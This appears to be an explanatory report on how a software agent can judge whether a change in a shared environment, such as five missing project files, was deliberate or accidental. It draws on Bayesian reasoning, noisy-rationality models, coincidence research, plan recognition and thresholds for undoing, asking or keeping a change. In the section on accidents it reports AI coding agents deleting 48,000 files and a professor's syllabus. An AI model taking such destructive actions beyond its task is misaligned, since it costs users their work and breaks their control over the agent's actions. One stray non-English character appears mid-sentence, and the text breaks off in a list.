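# Inferring whether a change in a shared environment was deliberate or accidental

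## The question and the ideas it needs

People who share a kitchen or a folder of computer files often come back to find it changed, and they judge from what they see whether somebody meant to change it. Software agents now face the same task. An agent here is a program that works for a person or organisation (its principal) by taking its own actions, such as editing files and running commands. It often works in a shared environment, which is a physical or digital place that it and others can all observe and alter. When that environment differs from how the agent last saw it, the agent can see the state change but usually not the actions that produced it.

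Suppose an agent is helping a researcher with a data project. On Monday evening the project folder holds forty files. On Tuesday morning the agent returns and finds thirty-five, with no message explaining why. It could restore the missing files from a backup, carry on without them, or stop and ask. The right choice depends on what happened overnight.

### Four questions in one

"What happened to the files?" runs together four separate questions:

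- Who made the change? It may have been the researcher, a colleague, another program, the agent itself in an earlier session, or nobody.
- Did they mean it? A change is deliberate if the person who made it intended its result, and accidental if nobody intended it.
- Was it correct? That is, does the project do better without the files?
- Does it bind the agent? That is, must the agent leave the files out and work around their absence?

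Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The researcher may delete five files on purpose, believing them to be old drafts, and do harm because one of them is the current version. A colleague may accidentally delete five temporary files and do no harm, because the software recreates them the next time it runs.

Austin (1956), in *A Plea for Excuses*, separates mistake from accident with two stories about neighbours who each keep a donkey in the same field. In the first, one of them decides to shoot his own donkey, takes aim, fires, and finds that he has killed his neighbour's. In the second, he aims at his own donkey, but the animals move as he fires and he hits his neighbour's instead. Austin leaves the reader to supply the words, and the natural ones are "by mistake" for the first story and "by accident" for the second. The man who shot by mistake hit the animal he aimed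 at. Similarly, the researcher who选 selected five files and confirmed the deletion removed the files they had selected, and only later learned that they were the wrong five. An agent that studies such a deletion closely may still find no sign of the error, because the error lay in what the researcher believed about the files.

Some results fall between deliberate and accidental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses a man who is paid to pump water into a house's cistern and keeps pumping after he realises the water is poisoned. He neither intends nor wants the harm, yet on the encyclopedia's account he poisons the household intentionally. A researcher who empties a folder to free disk space, knowing that this will break a colleague's script, is in a similar but less serious position. By the definitions above, the script's failure is accidental because nobody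 aimed at it. But the researcher accepted it, and an agent that repaired the script by restoring the files would take back the disk space the researcher wanted to free.

Whether a change binds the agent depends partly on whether the person who made it had the authority to do so. If the researcher owns the project and removed the files on purpose, the agent has good reason to leave them out even if it thinks removing them was unwise, though it can say so. If an intruder deleted them, the agent has no such reason, even if the deletion was deliberate. People also sometimes change a place to direct others. *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) reviews studies in which people claim a seat or close off a path by leaving a small object there. The object works because the next person infers that someone left it as a message, not because it physically blocks anyone.

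Jara-Ettinger and Schachner divide reading such traces into three steps: detecting that someone was there, reconstructing what they did, and explaining why they did it. These steps cover the questions of who made the change and whether they meant it. To answer the other two questions, an agent also needs to know what the project requires and who has authority over it.

### How changes happen by accident

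The most familiar kind of accident is the slip. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defines it as an action that the person did not intend, and uses roughly 1,000 incidents to classify what goes wrong between intention and act. He leaves out errors in choosing goals and making decisions, so a researcher who decides, after thinking it over, to delete the wrong five files has not slipped in his sense.

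Many of the slips Norman describes are well-formed actions in the wrong place. One person threw a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, which was in a different room. Norman quotes the psychologist William James on absent-minded people who went to their bedroom to dress for dinner, took off one garment after another and got into bed. Computer users also make what Norman calls mode errors, in which they do something that would be right if the program were in a different mode. In one experimental text editor, typing "edit" in command mode destroyed the entire manuscript, and then the ability to undo the damage.

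Slips like these can look purposeful afterwards. Someone who types a clean-up command into the wrong window leaves the wrong folder as orderly as the intended one would have been. Norman also notes that people sometimes take a long time to notice a slip, or never do, so a principal's silence about a change is weak evidence of approval.

A side effect is a change someone causes while pursuing something else. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot whose owner sends it to a door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. In the project folder, a colleague might switch to another branch (a parallel version of the project that version-control software keeps) and so remove from view every file that exists only on the branch he left.

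Tools can also do more than their users expect. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that Claude Code, a coding agent from the company Anthropic, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its title. A junction is a folder entry that leads to a folder stored somewhere else, so a program that treats it as an ordinary folder can delete files outside the folder it was meant to clean. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the professor also lost a year of lecture notes. Such cases are hard to judge from the outside because a person started the tool deliberately but did not intend the result.

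Finally, some changes happen without anyone acting at the time. For example, scheduled clean-up jobs, synchronisation software and failing disks all remove files. To include this kind of change, Shah and colleagues put a toy train in one of their simulated rooms. It moves along a fixed track, and its position reflects nobody's wishes. Software is a less clear case, because whoever wrote the clean-up rule may have wanted exactly this result.

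### Coherence, scope and tidiness

An agent that did not see the actions behind a change has to judge intent from the form of the change. Three aspects of form seem relevant: coherence, scope and tidiness. The literature has no standard definitions of these, so this report uses working definitions.

Coherence is how well one short rule or goal accounts for all parts of a change. If the five missing files were the only ones whose names began with "old", a few words describe the whole loss. If they were a budget, two photographs, a script and half a letter, an observer who considers only their names and contents has to list them. Whether the observer finds a rule depends on which properties they consider. These may also have been the five largest files in the folder. Nobody would discover that by reading the names, but a clean-up program might well delete files by size.

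Scope is how much a change affects compared with what its supposed purpose requires. If the purpose was to clear out old drafts, deleting five of them fits, but deleting the raw data as well goes well beyond it. An observer has to guess the purpose before judging scope, and almost any change looks proportionate if the guess is broad enough. For example, deleting 48,000 files is proportionate if the purpose was to wipe a disk.

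Tidiness is the degree to which a change leaves the environment consistent. If the project's index no longer lists the five files and no script tries to open them, the change is tidy. If the next run stops because a script cannot find its input, the change is less tidy. This may point to an accident, or to a researcher who stopped halfway and plans to finish later.

The closest ideas in psychology concern order and flaws. According to Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, people associate the creation of order with an agent from infancy onwards. Yet small imperfections also suggest that a person made something. People spot block towers with slight, humanlike errors faster than perfectly aligned ones, and they tend to think that overly perfect objects came from a factory. A very tidy deletion could therefore suggest a program rather than a careful person.

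### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Comparing explanations takes some probability, but no maths beyond fractions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a robot that sees shoes lined up at an entrance and can guess that somebody took the trouble to arrange them. The guess is reasonable, but how reasonable it is depends on the household.

In an invented example, somebody arranges the shoes on one day in four, and people kick them off on the other three days. Arranged shoes end up in line nine times in ten, and kicked-off shoes one time in ten. The prior probability that somebody arranged the shoes is the probability before the robot looks, which is 1/4. The likelihood of an explanation is the probability of the observation if that explanation is true. If the robot sees the shoes in line, the likelihood is 9/10 for arranging and 1/10 for kicking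 off.

Now count over forty days. The ten days of arranging give nine sightings of aligned shoes, and the thirty days of kicking off give three. Nine of the twelve sightings come from arranging, so once the robot has seen aligned shoes the probability of arranging is 9/12, or 3/4. This is the posterior probability. The general recipe, Bayes' rule, is to multiply each explanation's prior by its likelihood and divide by the total over all the explanations:

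P(arranged | aligned) = (1/4 × 9/10) / (1/4 × 9/10 + 3/4 × 1/10) = 3/4

Arranging produces aligned shoes 9/10 of the time, and 3/4 of aligned shoes come from arranging. These two fractions are easy to confuse.

The probability changes only if the likelihoods differ. If a narrow rack also forces kicked-off shoes into line nine times in ten, seeing aligned shoes leaves the probability at 1/4. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner report that people reason similarly, in that they stop inferring an agent when a natural force such as gravity could have produced the order, and sometimes lean towards thinking no agent was involved. The same arithmetic applies to five missing files, given figures for how often people and accidents remove files like these.

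### Reward functions, policies and noisy rationality

If the explanation is that somebody wanted something, the likelihood has to come from a model of how people act on their wants. A reward function describes what someone wants by giving states or actions numerical scores. Shah and colleagues use a simple one, a weighted sum of features of the state, such as the number of broken vases. A large negative weight on that feature describes a person who doesn't want vases broken. A policy gives the probability of each action available to the person in each state. The value of an action is the total reward expected from it, now and later.

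A perfectly rational person would always pick the action with the highest value. Real people do not, so the standard assumption is noisy rationality, which many papers call Boltzmann rationality: people choose better actions more often, but not always. In symbols, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), or written out:

P(action) = exp(β × value of that action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

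Here exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x, and β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If lining up the shoes is worth 1 to someone and leaving them is worth 0, that person lines them up 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1, and 95% when β is 3. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the parameter as running from completely random choice at zero to deterministic optimal choice at infinity.

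Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, retraces an argument for the exponential from the psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 work. The argument assumes that better actions are more probable, and that the ratio between two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference in their values, whatever other actions are available. With three actions, the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third equals the ratio of the first to the third, while the value differences add. The probability ratio must therefore be an exponential function of the value difference, because only an exponential turns sums into products in this way.

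Jeon and colleagues use the formula in reverse, to infer a person's reward function from what the person did. They start with a prior over possible reward functions and apply Bayes' rule, with noisy rationality as the likelihood. For example, suppose β is 3 and a resident is equally likely to value aligned shoes at 1 or not to care about them. The probability that the resident lines up the shoes is 0.95 if they care and 0.5 if they don't, so seeing them do it raises the probability that they care from 0.5 to about 0.66.

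That result depends on there being only two options. If there were ten ways to leave a pair of shoes and only one of them was in line, the likelihoods would be 0.69 and 0.1, and the posterior about 0.87. Jeon and colleagues warn that the observer never sees the list of options and may get it wrong. Near-duplicates on the list also distort the probabilities. In Pitis's example, ten of eleven equally good responses are paraphrases of one another, and the formula assigns those ten 91% of the probability together. An agent would make a similar error if it counted ten ways of deleting the same five files as ten options.

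β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. As Pitis points out, doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged, so we can't infer how careless a user is from their choices without specifying how much was at stake.

The formula's most serious weakness in handling accidents is the kind of error it allows. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) observes that a fixed β treats people's departures from their own interests as uniform random noise and leaves no room for systematic bias. Slips are far from uniform. With β at 1, the formula makes an action worth 10 less than the best one about 22,000 times less probable, so ruinous acts should almost never happen. Yet the writer who typed "edit" in the wrong mode committed one, because the writer did not know that it would cause a loss. An agent that explained every change as noisily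 rational choice would tend to conclude that whoever destroyed the manuscript wanted it gone. To avoid that, it has to treat accident as a separate explanation, with its own prior and likelihood.

### Kinds of evidence

Some of the evidence on how far form reveals intention is theoretical and comes from probability models and programs that infer plans or preferences from actions and their effects. Other evidence comes from psychology experiments in which people look at traces and say what happened, controlled tests of coding agents that encounter a user's edits, records of human edits labelled by intention, and reports from agents in everyday use. These sources differ in how reliably the right answer is known. In a controlled test, the experimenter made the change and knows whether it was deliberate. A label on an old edit is only as good as the labeller's access to the editor's reasons.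 News reports of lost files usually appear because something went badly wrong, so they show that a failure can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does.

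## Weighing a deliberate against an accidental explanation

An agent can't rule out an accident just because an accident was very unlikely to produce the exact change it sees. Suppose a folder held twenty files yesterday and five of them are missing today. There are 15,504 ways to choose five files from twenty, so an accident that removes five at random has a 1 in 15,504 chance of removing any particular five. If the agent treated that probability as small enough to rule out an accident, it would do so whichever five files were missing.

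The philosopher Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that if a hypothesis makes an observation impossible, the observation refutes it. If the hypothesis only makes the observation very improbable, it does not follow that the hypothesis is improbable. Sober concludes that such an observation can favour one hypothesis over another, but cannot count for or against a hypothesis considered alone.

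So the agent has to set explanations side by side and ask how probable each of them makes the change it sees. Bayes' rule has a convenient form for this:

P(deliberate | change) / P(accidental | change) = [P(change | deliberate) / P(change | accidental)] × [P(deliberate) / P(accidental)]

The left-hand side is the posterior odds, where odds of 2 to 1 mean a probability of two thirds. The first bracket on the right is the likelihood ratio and the second is the prior odds. The form of a change affects the posterior odds only through the likelihood ratio, and has no effect when that ratio is 1, as with the shoes on the narrow rack.

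### Coincidences and patterns

Psychologists have used the same comparison to explain why some chance events strike people as suspicious. On 11 September 2002, a year after the attacks on New York, the state lottery drew the numbers 9-1-1. Griffiths (2004) notes in *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories* that this draw had a probability of 1 in 1,000. A draw of 7-2-3 was equally likely, but nobody would have remarked on it.

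An event strikes people as a coincidence, on Griffiths's account, when another explanation would make it much more probable but is too implausible for the event to establish. Griffiths uses coin tosses to argue that the rarity of a kind of event doesn't explain this reaction. Four heads in four tosses of a fair coin have a probability of 0.0625. Fifteen heads and eight tails in 23 tosses have a lower probability, 0.0584, yet a typical sequence of that kind looks like ordinary chance.

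Vitányi, in *Randomness*, quotes an example that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave about two hundred years ago, in which letters laid out on a table spell "Constantinople". Chance is as likely to produce that order as any other. Because the order spells a real word, we conclude that a person arranged the letters. Laplace adds that if no language used the word, we would suspect nothing. Order is therefore a sign of a deliberate act only if somebody might have had a reason to produce that particular order, although experiments show that people readily take order alone as a sign of an agent.

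### Why coherence counts

Suppose five of 20 files are missing. Suppose also that anyone deleting five files deliberately would follow one of 50 equally likely simple rules, such as "the temporary files", "everything older than a year" or "all the images", and that each rule picks out a different set of five. Deliberate deletion then removes each of those 50 sets with probability 1/50 and never removes any of the other 15,454 possible sets. Random damage is equally likely to remove any set, so each has a probability of 1/15,504. If the missing files match one of the rules, their loss is therefore 15,504/50, or about 310, times as probable under deliberate deletion as under random damage.

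Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001), in *Randomness and Coincidences*, give the general formula. They compare a random process with a "regular" one, and calculate the probability of an observation under the regular process by adding up the contributions of all the rules it might follow:

P(change | regular) = sum over all rules of P(change | rule) × P(rule | regular)

If the missing files were both the temporary ones and the five largest, two rules would contribute and the total would be 2/50. The agent can conclude that the person had a rule in mind without deciding which one.

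The same argument can be made using description lengths, measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Picking out one of 15,504 sets of five takes about 13.9 bits, while picking out one of 50 rules takes about 5.6. The difference of roughly 8.3 bits corresponds to the factor of 310, because each bit saved doubles the likelihood ratio. Vitányi derives the same relation for strings of coin tosses. If a program much shorter than the string can generate it, a simple cause is about 2 to the power of (string length − program length) times more likely than chance to have produced it.

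*Coincidences and the encounter problem* (2011) offers a rival account based on complexity instead of probability. It treats an event as unexpected when it takes a lot of information to generate in the world but little for an observer to describe. It also objects that if simple structures are more probable, it is odd that coincidences often strike us precisely because they are simple. The likelihood comparison can explain this, because a simple outcome is more probable than a complicated one if a rule-following cause produced it, but not if chance did, and that difference makes it striking. Both accounts give about 8.3 bits for the missing files, but this number measures only how striking the loss is. An agent deciding what to believe also needs the priors.

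### Five missing files: an illustrative calculation

All the figures in this example are invented. Of the twenty files, the five that are missing are exactly the temporary ones. The agent considers three explanations:

- The researcher deleted the files deliberately.
- Somebody ran a clean-up command meant for another folder, and it ran in this one.
- Random corruption destroyed five files.

Before checking which files are missing, the agent gives these explanations probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A person and a clean-up command both follow a rule, so the agent assumes the same 50 possible rules for each.

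| Explanation | Prior | Probability of losing exactly these five | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate deletion | 0.6 | 1/50 | 0.012 | 67% |
| Misdirected clean-up command | 0.3 | 1/50 | 0.006 | 33% |
| Random corruption | 0.1 | 1/15,504 | 0.0000065 | 0.04% |

The probability of corruption falls from 10% to 0.04%, so the agent can mostly ignore it. But the odds of a deliberate deletion against a misdirected command are still 2 to 1, as they were before the agent looked. The deliberate explanation gained a few percentage points only because corruption became less likely. The files' coherence is good evidence that something selected them by a rule, but on these assumptions it is no evidence that anybody wanted the rule to apply in this folder.

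A loss that fits a program's usual behaviour very closely is evidence that the program caused it, and can count against intention. If clean-up commands follow only ten rules, and one of them is "delete the temporary files", the likelihood of the loss given a misdirected command rises to 1/10. The posterior probability of a misdirected command then rises to about 71%, against 29% for deliberate deletion.

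Real changes are often less neat. Suppose the missing files are four of the temporary ones and a letter. A strict version of the rules would wrongly exclude both a person and a command as the cause. Griffiths and Tenenbaum handle the same problem in a model of shared birthdays by letting some dates follow the rule and the rest fall anywhere in the year.

A rough equivalent for files is to assume that a person following a rule misses one file and deletes a wrong one instead one time in ten, and that a command does so one time in a hundred. There are 75 ways to make such a swap (five files to miss, fifteen to delete instead). If no other rule comes close to fitting, the posteriors are about 69% for deliberate deletion, 3% for a misdirected command and 28% for corruption. The one stray file makes corruption a serious possibility again, and it makes a misdirected command very unlikely because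 programs seldom make exceptions. If the deletion was deliberate, the letter may still have been included by mistake, so the agent would do well to ask about that file in particular.

### Which rules to allow

The more rules the agent considers, the less a match counts against corruption. With 50 rules, random corruption matches one of them by luck about once in 310 times. With 5,000 rules, each selecting a different set of five files, it matches one about one time in three. The likelihood ratio against corruption then falls from 310 to about 3, and the final probability of corruption rises from 0.04% to 3.5%.

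There is no neutral list of rules. One candidate is every pattern that a short computer program can generate. *Subjective randomness as statistical inference*, by Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues, shows that this choice leads to the standard mathematical measure of randomness, the length of the shortest program that generates a sequence minus the length of the sequence. But no method can compute the shortest program in every case. The list also includes patterns that people don't recognise. For instance, a short program can generate a sequence of heads and tails that follows the binary digits of π, but the sequence looks random to people. Griffiths and colleagues therefore restrict the rules to patterns people can detect, such as repetition, alternation and symmetry.

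An agent needs to consider a somewhat different set of rules, those that people and programs use to select files, whether or not an observer would spot them. These include selecting by age, size, type or folder. They probably don't include selecting files whose names have a prime number of letters, although that rule is short.

The rules also need not be equally likely. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 93 students to rate how big a coincidence various sets of birthdays would be. Their model gave every rule the same weight and predicted the order of the ratings well, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But the students thought four birthdays in the same month were a bigger coincidence than the model did, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest giving that rule a higher prior. The agent could also give "temporary files" a higher prior if people in this project often delete them.

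The students also gave higher ratings to larger sets of unrelated dates. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that more dates offer more chances to find a complicated pattern or a date that matters personally. An agent comparing hundreds of missing files on dozens of properties also has many chances to find a coincidental pattern.

Two episodes in London show why it matters whether an explanation is proposed before or after a pattern is seen. *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes how the physician John Snow suspected a water pump during the cholera outbreak of 1854, and then found the cases clustered tightly around it. During the Second World War, many Londoners believed that German flying bombs were falling in clusters. R. D. Clarke later divided 144 square miles of south London into small squares and counted the bombs that had hit each one,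 537 in all. The counts matched what a uniform random scatter would produce. Snow found a cluster around the pump he already suspected, whereas Londoners could have noticed clusters of bombs in many different places, and random scatter always has some.

The same caution applies to concluding that something was random. *Should you believe that this coin is fair?* argues that confidence in a random source depends entirely on which alternatives the observer considers. It describes an observer who allows for biases that change over time and then often mistakes random sequences for slightly biased ones. The agent's 0.04% for corruption likewise applies only to the three explanations and 50 rules in its calculation, which cannot reveal a synchronisation fault that affects only temporary files if that explanation was left out.

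### How much the prior matters

Griffiths tested how people combine a pattern with what they already believe. Some participants read about drugs meant to influence the sex of baby rats, and others about people who claimed to influence coin tosses by psychic power. Everyone saw the same numbers, ranging from 47 to 99 males (or heads) out of 100. The rat group accepted much less extreme results as evidence. Their answers to 63 males were about the same as the other group's answers to 87 heads.

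Griffiths then inferred the priors that best explained people's choices between "coincidence" and "compelling evidence". The median prior was 0.23 for the drugs and 0.0004 for psychic power. Under his formula, eight males in eight births, or eight heads in eight tosses, is about 28 times more probable if there is some influence than if there is none. Such a result raises the probability of an influence from 0.23 to about 0.89 for the drugs, but only from 0.0004 to about 0.01 for psychic power.

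The same thing happens with files. Suppose the researcher is on holiday and clean-up jobs run every night, so that the priors are 0.05 for deliberate deletion, 0.85 for a misdirected command and 0.1 for corruption. The pattern of the loss hasn't changed, but the probability of deliberate deletion is now about 6% instead of 67%. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's 2007 experiments led them to think that people judge the strength of coincidences fairly accurately, and go wrong mainly by overestimating how plausible a new cause is. If agents resemble people in this, their estimates of how often anyone deliberately deletes files in that environment need more checking than their judgments of the pattern.

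### Adding tidiness and scope

Return to the original priors, with deliberate deletion at 67% and a misdirected command at 33%. The agent now notices that the project's index used to list the temporary files, and that somebody or something has removed the entry. Assume that this happens with probability 0.8 after a deliberate deletion and 0.1 after a misdirected command. The tidy index is then eight times more probable if the deletion was deliberate, and the odds go from 2 to 1 up to 16 to 1:

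P(deliberate | files and index) ≈ (0.012 × 0.8) / (0.012 × 0.8 + 0.006 × 0.1) ≈ 94%

(Corruption is too improbable by now to affect the result.)

Tidiness helped distinguish the two explanations, while coherence did not, because the agent expected a person to be more likely than a misdirected command to leave the index updated. If the clean-up program normally updates the index itself, the second probability is about 0.8 instead of 0.1. The updated index then favours neither explanation, and the probability of the deliberate one stays at 67%. The agent should therefore find out which programs tidy up automatically before treating a tidy result as a sign of intention. Some pairs of explanations predict exactly the same traces, so further inspection can't distinguish them.

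The scope of a change can be weighed in the same way. Suppose the temporary files have also vanished from a neighbouring project that the researcher had no obvious reason to touch. The probability of this might be 0.05 if the researcher was deliberately tidying the first folder, and 0.4 if a command ran in the wrong place. The extra damage is then eight times more probable under the accidental explanation, which cancels the evidence from the index and returns the probability of the deliberate explanation to 67%.

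If the neighbouring project is untouched, the evidence slightly favours a deliberate change. Deliberate tidying would leave that project untouched with probability 0.95, and a misdirected command would do so with probability 0.6, because such commands often stay within one folder. The probability that the change was deliberate therefore rises only from 94% to about 96%. Changes to the neighbouring project would be strong evidence of an accident, because deliberate tidying rarely extends that far.

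The comparison also makes it harder to justify a change by guessing a purpose broad enough to make it look proportionate. In another of Griffiths and Tenenbaum's models, each rule divides probability equally among the observations it covers, so a broad rule gives each one less than a narrow rule does. "The researcher wanted the temporary files gone" predicts one particular loss. "The researcher wanted to get rid of things she no longer needed" might fit 500 losses, and if it fits them equally well, it gives each a probability of 1/500. The broader purpose can still be the more probable explanation, but it needs a much higher prior.

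### Counting the same clue twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios, as in the last few steps, is safe only if the clues are independent given each explanation. This means that once we assume an explanation, knowing one clue doesn't change the probability of another. Griffiths and Tenenbaum state the rule for independent observations, using logarithms so that they can add the evidence instead of multiplying it.

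Clues in a shared environment often fail this test. Suppose the temporary files are missing from three neighbouring projects instead of one. An agent that treats each project as a separate clue multiplies three factors of eight and gets a factor of 512 in favour of a misdirected command. Starting from odds of 16 to 1 for deliberate deletion, it ends with odds of 32 to 1 for the misdirected command, a probability of about 97%.

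But a single command run one level too high would clear all three projects at once, and so would a researcher who had decided to tidy the whole disk. Once the agent knows that one neighbouring project has lost its temporary files, it should expect the same of the others under either explanation. The second and third projects therefore add almost no evidence, and the probability that the command was the cause stays at about 33%.

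The correct calculation multiplies the probability of the first clue by the probability of the second given the first, and so on, separately for each explanation:

P(A and B | explanation) = P(A | explanation) × P(B | A, explanation)

These conditional probabilities are hard to estimate, so the agent can instead check whether a single action would have produced several of the clues, and if so, count them as one. For example, if one program updates an index entry, a file list and a log, the three updates are one piece of evidence about tidiness. Coherence and tidiness can also overlap, because a program that selects files by rule may also clean up the index.

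### Undoing, keeping or asking

A probability does not tell the agent what to do. For that it also needs to know how much it would gain by undoing an accident and how much it would lose by undoing something the researcher wanted. Counting the result of leaving things alone as zero, undoing is worthwhile only if:

p(accident) × gain > p(deliberate) × loss

If every change is either accidental or deliberate, this is the same as requiring p(accident) to exceed loss / (gain + loss). When the loss is 20 times the gain, the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.952. The agent in the example puts the probability of an accident at 33%, so it should not restore the files. An agent that had counted the three neighbouring projects separately would have reached 97% and restored them. With a threshold this high, a mistake in handling the evidence can easily change the decision.

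The rule is a version of one Horvitz developed for software assistants in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His assistant, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the user had that goal and whether the program acted on it. The program should act when the probability is above the point at which acting and not acting are equally good. For the missing files, the goal is having them back. The gain is how much better it is to restore the files than to leave them missing if the researcher wants them, and the loss is how much worse it is if she doesn't.

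The threshold depends on the stakes. If the missing files were the only copies of a survey's responses and the backup was due to expire in an hour, the gain from restoring them might be ten times the loss. The threshold would then fall to 1/11, or about 9%, so the agent should restore the files at the same 33% probability at which it should leave the temporary ones alone.

Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, presents Horvitz's analysis as a choice between acting, asking and waiting. The system first considers four questions: whether acting is worth it, whether it knows enough, whether the timing is right and whether the user can stay in control. If the answer to any of them is no, it asks or waits. This checklist is easier to apply than a calculation. It is also more cautious, because a large gain cannot make up for weak evidence. In the case of the expiring backup, an agent following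 the checklist might lose the survey while it waited for an answer.

Asking has a cost too. It interrupts the researcher and delays the work. Let the gain from a correct restoration be 1, the loss from a wrong one 20, and the cost of asking 0.1, and assume that the researcher answers promptly and correctly. The agent then restores the files only if they disappeared by accident. With p standing for p(accident), the three options are worth:

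- keep the change: 0
- undo it: p − 20 × (1 − p)
- ask: p − 0.1

Asking is better than keeping the change when p, the probability that it was accidental, is above 0.1, and better than undoing it when p is below 0.995. When p is 0.33, asking is worth about 0.23 and undoing about −13. If the neighbouring projects are intact and the index is tidy, p is about 0.04, and the agent should keep the change without asking the researcher. Being able to ask raises the threshold for undoing without permission from 0.952 to 0.995. Asking would be the best choice for some values of p unless the penalty for asking exceeded about 0.95.

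Horvitz found the same pattern of two thresholds. The system does nothing below the lower one, asks the user between them and acts above the higher one. He also let the values depend on the situation. For instance, an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else. LookOut's users could also set the thresholds themselves.

Assuming a prompt and correct answer is optimistic. The researcher may not remember which command she ran, may never have noticed that it ran in the wrong folder, or may not reply at all. LookOut withdrew its questions after a while, but waited longer when it estimated that the user probably wanted help.

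Horvitz's principles suggest another option in such cases, doing less but doing it correctly. The agent could copy the missing files from the backup to a separate place, leave the project folder unchanged, and tell the researcher where the copies are. If this secured 0.8 of the gain when the deletion was accidental and caused a harm of only 0.2 when it was deliberate, it would be worth doing whenever p exceeded 0.2. At 33%, asking her is still slightly better, but asking is no use if the backup expires before she returns. The harm would be far greater than 0.2, though, if she had deleted the files because they contained confidential data.

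## Recognising plans and goals from their effects

Plan recognition means inferring a person's goal and plan from their actions or the effects of those actions. It is the reverse of planning, which starts with a goal and searches for actions that achieve it. An agent can estimate how probable a change is under a particular goal by working out what a person with that goal would do.

### The smallest set of plans

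In 1986 Henry Kautz and James Allen proposed that an observer look for the smallest set of plans that covers all the observations. Kautz illustrates the idea with four activities in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (1991). Hiking involves going to the woods, and cashing a cheque involves going to the bank. Hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods, while robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to the bank.

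An observer who sees someone get a gun can conclude only that the person is going hunting or robbing a bank. If the person then goes to the bank, a single plan, robbery, explains both observations. The innocent explanation needs two plans, hunting and cashing a cheque, so the observer concludes that this is a robbery. If the observer learns that no robbery is under way, the two-plan explanation becomes the remaining one with the fewest plans.

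This is a strict form of coherence. If five files are missing from a project folder and their entry is missing from the folder's index, a single plan to tidy up covers both facts, and the rule ranks it above two unrelated explanations. But the result depends on what counts as a plan, because a very broad plan would cover almost anything. Kautz concedes that it may be hard to say which activities are ends in themselves, and that "stay alive" may be the only one.

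Counting plans also ignores how common they are. Many more people cash a cheque on the way to a hunting trip than rob a bank. Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman treated plan recognition as probabilistic reasoning, in which the observer believes the most probable explanation given the evidence. Suppose that of every 10,000 people who get a gun and go to a bank on the same day, ten are robbers and the rest are hunters on an errand. The probability of a robbery is then 0.1%, even though robbery explains both actions with a single plan. Kautz accepts that taking account of how likely each plan is gives the probabilistic approach a major strength, but points out that the calculations become much harder when the observer's language can describe an infinite number of plans.

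Whether the person wants the observer to understand also matters. Kautz distinguishes keyhole recognition from intended recognition, in which the observer can assume that the person is acting so as to make their intentions clear. Keyhole recognition applies when a researcher deletes five files without thinking about the agent, and intended recognition applies when she moves them to a folder called "do not use". The distinction affects the likelihoods. If the researcher normally leaves the agent a note, a missing note is evidence against a deliberate deletion, but only weak evidence if she doesn't know that the agent uses the folder. Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, adds obstructed recognition, in which the person knows about the observer and tries to prevent recognition.

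### Comparing the costs of plans

Kautz's observer can recognise only plans already written into a library. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) removed the need for a library. Its observer has a list of possible goals and knows what each action requires, what it changes and how much effort it takes. A planner, which is a program that searches for a low-effort sequence of actions leading to a goal, can then construct the plans.

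Under their 2009 definition, a goal explains the observations if at least one of its lowest-cost plans contains the observed actions in the right order, possibly with unseen actions in between. The planner finds the lowest cost of achieving the goal, then the lowest cost of achieving it with a plan that includes the observed actions. If the two costs are equal, the goal stays on the list.

Ramírez and Geffner, in *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (2016), give the example of someone who starts in room A and is heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees them go from A to B and later from F to G. Some shortest routes to I and K include both moves, but no shortest route to C does, so the observer rules out C.

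This rule assumes that people never waste a step. Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* describes a walker who crosses a grid and reaches one of six possible destinations by a slightly roundabout path. Because the path doesn't follow a shortest route to any of them, the 2009 rule would reject all six, including the one the walker reached.

Their 2010 method therefore gives each goal a probability. For a goal G and observed actions O, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that does not. The method uses the difference between their costs:

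Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−β × Δ(G, O))

As in noisy rationality, a higher β means that people more reliably choose the plan that takes less effort. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the likelihood is P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ)). If Δ is negative, avoiding the observed actions would have taken a person with this goal more effort than including them, and the likelihood is above one half. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihoods with the priors.

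An ordinary, unmodified planner can do all this. Ramírez and Geffner add to the problem an artificial fact that becomes true only when someone has performed the observed actions in order. They run the planner twice for each goal, once requiring that fact to be true at the end of the plan and once requiring it to be false.

Suppose a colleague's command history shows that he copied the project folder to an external drive. He may want to back up the project, move it to a new computer or free disk space, and these goals are equally probable beforehand. Each action has a cost of 1, and β is 1.

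- To back up the project, he can copy it to the drive in one action or upload it to a server in three.
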